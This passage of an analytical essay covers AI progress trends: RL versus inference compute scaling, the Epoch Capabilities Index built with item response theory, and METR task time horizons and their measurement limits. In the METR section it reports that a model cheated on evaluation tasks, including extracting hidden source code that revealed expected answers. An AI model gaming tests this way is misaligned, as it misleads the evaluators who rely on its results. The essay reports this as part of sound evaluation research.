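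The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. After RL, Qwen3 used fewer distinct approaches per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), yet 12.7% of its answers took an approach that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. The original model might have used these approaches if given a thousand more attempts, so this doesn't settle whether they were new. Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, RL mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened wrong ones.

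For a customer, making an existing ability dependable can be worth as much as adding a new one, since few people will pay for 1,024 attempts and then search for the right answer. The distinction matters more for forecasts, because if RL mainly brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining, its gains will eventually depend on better pretraining. These experiments used small models and fairly narrow training data, so I would not infer much from them about how far frontier models generalise.

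### Ord's estimate of the cost

Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL has produced large gains for the compute added only because developers started with so little of it. His main evidence, as of October 2025, is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

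From this he concludes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain: 10 times the RL compute is worth about 3 times the inference compute, and 10,000 times is worth about 100 times. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits reasonably well, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. (Straight lines through the two sets of figures imply about 4,000-fold and 7,000-fold for a rise from 20% to 80%, so 10,000 is a rounded figure.)

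Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching one of these improvements with inference alone takes about 1,000 times the compute. For RL, Ord doubles the number of tenfold increases again, from three to six, which gives a factor of a million. Returns are poor partly because RL gives the model little to learn from. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token, but an RL attempt of many thousands of tokens may only be marked right or wrong.

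Developers paid for this scaling because even a tenfold increase in RL compute adds little to the total cost of training when RL is a tiny part of it. The table follows Ord's reasoning, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |
| 100 | 101 | 818% |

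If Ord's straight line holds, every row after the first brings the same improvement, but the price rises steeply once RL compute matches pretraining compute. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind. He wrote that one more tenfold increase in RL compute might be affordable, but that another millionfold increase for a model like Grok 4 would take five years of the world's electricity.

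That would leave inference compute as the main thing to scale. The first reasoning models added only about 1% to the cost of training, according to Ord, but most of their headline results needed about 30 times as much inference compute. A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

### How long the burden lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that extra inference is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve. But the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, as hardware improves and smaller models are trained to imitate bigger ones. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2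 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later.

The fall in cost is good evidence against the claim that a particular ability will stay expensive. It helps less if someone always wants the best available model, because each new frontier ability may arrive at a high price. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small imitator models, which tend to be more brittle, and so exaggerate the fall in cost.

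The other objection is that Ord's millionfold estimate is very uncertain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and Ord had only a few points for estimating the slopes. Better methods can also make a slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a common older one. If frontier developers doubled their slope, a GPT-sized step would require a thousandfold increase in RL compute by Ord's other estimates, instead of a millionfold one. Even a thousandfold increase, though, would be unaffordable for a company that already uses half its training compute for RL.

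A fixed exchange rate between RL and inference compute also fails on hard tasks. Epoch AI points out that RL has enabled models to do some tasks, including many in METR's tests, that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. For those tasks, comparing the compute used for RL with the compute used for longer reasoning understates what RL achieved.

### A one-off gain from a low base?

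If Ord is right, the faster progress since 2024 may be temporary. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the academic version of his essay, Ord attributes the previous year's impressive gains to RL's "very low base" and expects further increases on that scale to become impractical soon. On this view, companies scaled up a new method quickly while it was cheap and will slow down now that it is expensive.

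There is good evidence that RL compute started from a low base. RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold rise in RL compute between o1 and o3. Epoch found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others, so the faster progress coincided with the growth in RL compute. But this doesn't show that RL compute caused most of the speed-up, because developers were improving their data and methods at the same time.

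It is also unclear whether RL has exhausted the gains that need little compute. RL for a new kind of work may start near the bottom of its own S-curve, so the weak transfer that limits RL today could also leave many such gains for later. According to Epoch AI, much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into domains beyond mathematics and programming. How long this can continue depends on whether developers can build reliable checkers for less clearly defined work. More pretraining should also help if the chess result holds for frontier models.

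If RL compute's low starting base is the main reason for recent fast progress, progress should slow in 2026. Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts implies two tenfold increases in RL compute between o1 and GPT-5, released less than a year apart. Once RL's share of training compute stops rising, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total. At the fivefold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues assume, that is 0.7 of a tenfold increase per year, so RL compute would add to capability at about a third of its earlier pace. Progress should fall back towards its pre-2024 rate, though perhaps only later in 2026, because Ord allowed for one more affordable jump. If progress stays fast, longer reasoning would have to make up the difference, which should raise the cost of each frontier task. If capability kept rising at least as fast without faster growth in training compute or in the cost per task,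 the low base could not be the main explanation.

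## Capability indices built from many benchmarks

If RL's low starting base explained the recent gains, progress should have begun to slow in 2026. Testing this requires a measure of capability that stays comparable for several years, but Epoch AI finds that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

In July 2025, Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the benchmark saturated 14 months after its launch.

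Scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle sets have also risen quickly. Leading models scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in March 2025, and Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, followed in March 2026. People could solve all of the games, while the best model at the time scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

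None of these tests could show a trend over five years, because the early models would all score near 0% and the later ones near 100%.

### Changed problems, harnesses and faulty tests

Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable, even during the benchmark's short useful life. The corrected FrontierMath that Epoch published in June 2026 fixed errors affecting 42% of the problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Correcting an answer key can raise scores even if the models haven't improved, but here the correction can't explain much of the rise. Astra's 97.6% is 42 problems out of 43, and it would have scored 84% even if the seven removed problems all counted as failures.

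The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter more. It presents the tasks, passes on the model's moves and controls how much of the earlier record the model can still read. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher figure and describes the benchmark as saturated.

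The higher figure better shows what the model can do with its maker's own tools, but the foundation treats the lower one as the like-for-like result. Plotting Opus 5's 30% from July next to Astra's 99.9% would make a difference in software look like six weeks of progress.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If correct code failed on all of them, a programmer who didn't know the official solutions could score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been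 trained on some of the problems, and a model that has memorized the official solution can pass even a faulty test. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

### How to compare models that took different tests

Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers, offers a way round the short lives of benchmarks. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

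P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With *a* = 1, a model two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance, and one two units below has a 12% chance.

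Nobody knows these values in advance, so a program searches for the values that best reproduce all the observed results. Suppose three models have each taken an easy test, a hard test or both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *a* be 1 throughout, all the questions within a test be equally hard, and the easy test have difficulty 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
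| W | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| X | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Z | not taken | 88% | 6 |

Model X links the two tests because it took both. Its 88% on the easy test puts its ability at 2, and its 12% on the hard test puts that test two units higher, at 4. Z's 88% on the hard test then puts Z at 6. W and Z never took the same test, but the calculation places them six units apart. It also predicts that W would get about 2% on the hard test and Z would get 99.8% on the easy one.

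The formula also shows that a nearly saturated test measures ability imprecisely. Raising a score from 50% to 51% moves the estimated ability by 0.04 units, but raising it from 98% to 99% moves it by 0.7. Near the top, the effect of one faulty question can therefore look like a large improvement. Applied literally to ARC-AGI-3, the formula makes the gap between Astra's two harness results slightly larger than the rise from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. That is a poor estimate of the harness's effect, because a score of 99.9% is too close to the maximum to measure ability precisely.

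### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, because many developers publish only total scores. The score on a benchmark replaces the probability, and *b* becomes the difficulty of the whole benchmark.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Comparisons across benchmarks therefore depend heavily on models scored on several of them, and the researchers left out any model with results on three or fewer. They used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

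Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling both while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the capability gap between them.

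The best models' scores rise in nearly straight lines over time. This is more interesting because the calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't guarantee that pattern.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It counts the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate tests, which avoids comparing scores on one with scores on the other. But this may give FrontierMath extra weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves is much like counting it twice.

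Other faults of the individual tests carry over. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because when almost every model scores near zero, the program has little information about where the curve begins to rise. Difficulty here means difficulty for AI models, which needn't match what people find hard, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) points out.

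A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Adding more programming tests to the index could therefore have put Fable 5.1 ahead.

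Still, a single index number summarizes benchmark performance well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. The index is not a good summary of performance at work, however. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

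### The change of pace in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting a line with one bend to the scores of the best models. The bend fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year on their scale before the bend and by 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. These rates are equivalent to about 8 and 16 points a year on the public index. Aigazine reports that Epoch's own figures for the public index are 8.1 and 15.3.

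The researchers also tested their method on simulated data. When the data included a doubling of pace, the method usually found the change within two or three months. But when the data included no change, it still found one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. The real result also fell just short of their threshold of a twofold change. The bend of April 2024 is therefore fairly weak evidence on its own.

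In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more demanding test and found a speed-up on three of four measures. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task lengths, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch built the mathematics index from results on individual questions, using the two-parameter formula.

Epoch compared eight descriptions of each trend:

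- a single straight line
- a line that could bend once
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with an added logarithmic term, which steepens slowly
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones, then added the next model, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this through the rest of the data. Epoch mainly compared errors over the six months after each cutoff, which is long enough to count as a forecast but short enough for the few years of data available.

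Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, and another used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, and one of these filled in the days between records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. All four versions led to the same main conclusions. Epoch then removed single models, or stretches of days, to check whether a different curve would rank first.

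The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the ECI, task lengths and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was two to three times as steep. The researchers already knew when reasoning models had arrived and that they were better, which gave this description an advantage that cross-validation couldn't remove. The "reasoning" label also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, Epoch cautions, including heavier RL and more inference compute, so the result shows when progress sped up more clearly than why.

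WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, since a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at conditions like these. That would fit the weak transfer in the RL experiments, and it would mean that the headline speed-up overstates progress on work that developers haven't trained for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change. It remains unclear how general the speed-up is, because the only exception has so little data and the three measures that did speed up are dominated by mathematics and programming.

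### Faster than before 2024, or still getting faster?

AI can be improving faster than it did before 2024 even if its progress is no longer speeding up. If capability rises by 8 points a year until 2024 and by 15 points a year from then on, progress stays faster than it was before 2024 but speeds up only around the time of the change.

Epoch's April study supports the first claim much more than the second. Several of the curves representing continuing acceleration predicted almost as well as the two straight lines representing a single change of pace, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate.

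More months of data helped. In an update from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set records, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models since GPT-4. Where the two lines overlap, in September 2024, the reasoning line is already nearly 5 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. (The older rate comes out at 6 here and 8 in the earlier analysis partly because the earlier one included models from before 2023.)

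The table uses Epoch's September data, except for GPT-6 Astra, whose score comes from Barry and Lee. The last column is the average pace since the model in the row above.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 26 |
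| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – | 15 |

The individual rates are rough, because an error of two points greatly changes a rate measured over a few months, and Epoch's published scores shift by about a point as it adds results. Even so, it is fairly clear that the index surged in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and then rose at a roughly steady pace that was faster than before the surge. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra it rose by about 15 points a year, the same as Epoch's average since April 2024. Up to September 2026, the index showed neither a slowdown nor a further acceleration.

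"Steady" refers to the index's own scale. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores track the logarithm of task length quite well. By their conversion, a constant rise of 0.55 units a year would multiply task length by about 7.6 every year.

The latest scores may be the first sign of faster progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a new record and above the pre-Astra trend. Epoch's September trend line gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, so its score would have been unusual, but not impossible, if the old trend had continued.

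Epoch had also just changed how it calculates the index. Instead of searching for one best set of values, it now weighs many plausible sets, which gives better-justified error ranges (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Comparing the 174 with the September line therefore mixes any real progress with the effect of the new method.

Saturated tests add to the uncertainty. Under the two-parameter formula, a score of 100% corresponds to infinite ability, so a researcher may have to "clip" it to a slightly lower value. With *a* = 1, clipping to 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, while clipping to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the new index. Perfect scores will become more common as models improve, so the problem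 is worst for the models that would reveal an acceleration.

A second composite index ranks the leading models in the same order. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, 5 points above September's GPT-6 Astra. But the index's scores are no easier to compare over time. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points in September, then in November described a model with 57 points as level with it. Either the index or the test settings must have changed in between.

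One new record isn't enough to establish an acceleration among public models. A few more models above the September line, scored by the new method throughout, would be much stronger evidence. (Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models, is a separate matter.)

The case against a slowdown early in 2026 is stronger. If the pace had fallen back to 6 or 8 points a year after GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model in September would have scored about 160 or 161, but Astra scored 166. That counts against the idea that a one-off gain from RL had already run out by the start of the year, although Ord's argument allowed for one more affordable jump. It doesn't rule out his wider explanation, because the index doesn't measure price or speed. Five points gained by reasoning ten times as long count the same as five points gained at no extra cost.

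## How long a task AI can complete

METR introduced a measure of task length called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

### From human working time to a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current method, which starts with about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher usually estimates its length.

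Each model then attempts every task several times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, a program fits a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here *t* is the length of the task and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch uses for its index. The program fits *h* and *β* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with a shallow slope can have a long 50% horizon but a short 80% horizon.

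On METR's original set of tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply a slope of about 0.58, which gives the other success rates in the table.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
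| 20 hours | 30% |

If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of every task, as the formula for per-step accuracy assumes, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon is much shorter, probably because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model. METR found this variation with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

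The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unsupervised. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

### The trend since GPT-4

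In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and retested many of the older models. The first five rows of the table come from that release.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
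| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | – |

The Opus 4.6 figure includes a correction that METR made in March. The Decoder reported the Mythos figure in May, when METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

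The intervals are wide mainly because they account for how the results might differ if METR had chosen a completely different set of tasks. Two models that attempted the same tasks can therefore be compared more reliably than their overlapping intervals suggest.

How fast the horizon is growing depends heavily on the starting year:

| Starting year | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
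| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

These rates produce very different forecasts. In two years, Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes would grow to about 70 hours at the rate since 2019, but to about 1,600 hours, most of a working year, at the rate since 2024. The shorter doubling times are good evidence that growth sped up after 2023. But the estimate since 2024 is a poor basis for a long forecast because it depends on few models over a short period.

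The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the original tasks, the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024, or grown about tenfold a year, compared with 17-fold on the new tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend became steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

### Estimates near the limit

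In early 2026, METR found a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches a 50% success rate at a longer task length, so the mistake made their 50% horizons too long. Correcting it on 3 March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

That analysis focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon at the time. METR recalculated the model's horizon as if it had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The added successes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, but nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and removing them lets it fall more steeply.

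Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, were excluded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the model's high scores on them seemed legitimate. The drop may just reflect how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Errors in the human times probably inflate the longest horizons too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks are probably at the top of the range because someone overestimated their length. One correction for this gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 hours 40 minutes, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

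None of these changes would undo a rise from minutes to hours, but they make it hard to tell whether a recent model is slightly above or below the trend. Someone looking for a slowdown in 2026 would need to know that.

### Running out of long tasks

The larger set of tasks included 31 that METR expected to take people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and no task in the set was longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated in its progress report for February.

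When a model can complete nearly all the tasks in a benchmark, its time horizon becomes extremely uncertain, rather than leveling off as a percentage score does. The model fails too few long tasks to show the task length at which its success rate falls below half.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how bad this can get. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

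| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | – |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. By the first figure, GPT-5.6 Sol would be slightly behind Opus 4.6 from four months earlier, and by the third it would be more than 20 times ahead. Nobody could use this result to tell whether progress was slowing or accelerating.

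By September, METR was relying on other kinds of test. METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, including a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's 20 November update on time horizons, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

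Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 40 hours in September means a doubling every four months. This is some evidence against a return to the slower pace seen before 2024, but it isn't very strong. With the old seven-month doubling time, the September figure would have been about 24 hours. That is lower by a factor of 1.7, and METR's intervals have often covered a factor of two in each direction. The February and November figures also come from different sets of tasks, so the difference between 89 days and 3.6 months doesn't show that growth has slowed.

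Models did much worse on work that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A working-week horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do everything a researcher does in a week, since much of that time may go into deciding what is worth doing.

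The UK AI Security Institute tracks progress on its own cybersecurity tasks. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, and found that the newest models were above the earlier trend on the institute's tasks. This makes it less likely that fast growth is specific to METR's tasks. But a computer can usually check whether a cyberattack has worked, so the results are weak evidence about the models' judgment.

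### Artificial tasks and slow testers

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are artificial and that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group of testers. METR accepts part of this. Its testers are skilled but lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and thinks their times are probably longer than an expert in the job would need. It also acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and that models do worse on messier tasks.

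Slow testers would affect the horizon much more than its growth. If they took three times as long as experts on every task, every horizon would be three times as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. A bias that grew with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose the measured times were right for one-minute tasks but double the correct time for 1,000-minute tasks. An apparent rise of ten doublings would really be nine, and the true doubling time would be about 11% longer than the measured one.

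*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty about the time humans need for each task affects METR's estimates. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, which could change the doubling time.

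The artificial tasks are a more serious problem, because they might affect the growth rate as well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends. However, the horizons differed greatly between domains, and many of the data were less robust. The data also still come mostly from benchmarks, so they can't show whether ordinary work follows the same trend.

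### What a 50% success rate means

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, has questioned what a 50% success rate means. For most purposes, a tool that fails half the time is useful only if someone can easily spot the failures. METR also reports 80% horizons and says they have followed a very similar trend. It doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

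On real work, the trend may depend on the success rate required. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from AI companies imply 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

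Someone could read the same data more optimistically, partly because of the success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

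This is a rough extrapolation from two success rates for each month, and researchers may have given the models harder work as they improved. Still, it suggests that models can get much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. Marcus's objection would then apply to how fast models improve as well as to how good they are now. Improvement would be rapid for a company that can check the results but very small for one that needs dependable work.

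### An exponential or an S-curve?

A trend that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* explains progress through two technologies, base models and then reasoning, and fits S-curves to METR's data. METR replies that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and that small changes in data from the early part of an S-curve can produce very different estimates of its ceiling. This is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate, but it also means the early data can't rule out a ceiling.

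The simplest S-curve for the horizon *H* at time *T* is

H = L/(1 + e^(−k(T − m)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the initial growth rate and *m* is the time at which the horizon reaches half of *L*. Far below the ceiling, *H* grows almost exponentially. As it approaches the ceiling, the doubling time at the current growth rate lengthens by a factor of 1/(1 − H/L). For a horizon that initially doubles every four months, the formula gives these figures:

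| Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Exponential forecast divided by actual horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 months | 1.1 |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 1.3 |
| 50% | 8 months | 2 |
| 75% | 16 months | 4 |
| 90% | 40 months | 10 |

A model's measured horizon could be off by a factor of two in either direction, so one result could hardly reveal the ceiling before the horizon was halfway to it. Several models in a row could reveal it earlier if each fell further below the exponential forecast. METR would have to test them on the same tasks, including many that took people well over 100 hours, and time people on those tasks instead of estimating. Otherwise a change in the tasks could look like a change in the trend.

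Separate results for models with and without reasoning would help too, because the two-technology explanation predicts that the gains from reasoning will level off. If those gains leveled off and the overall horizon still doubled every four months, something else would have to be driving the growth.

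## What progress costs in compute, methods and money

AI progress has two main inputs, computation and better ways of using it. Researchers combine them as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The yearly growth factor of effective compute is therefore the product of the growth factors of those two inputs.

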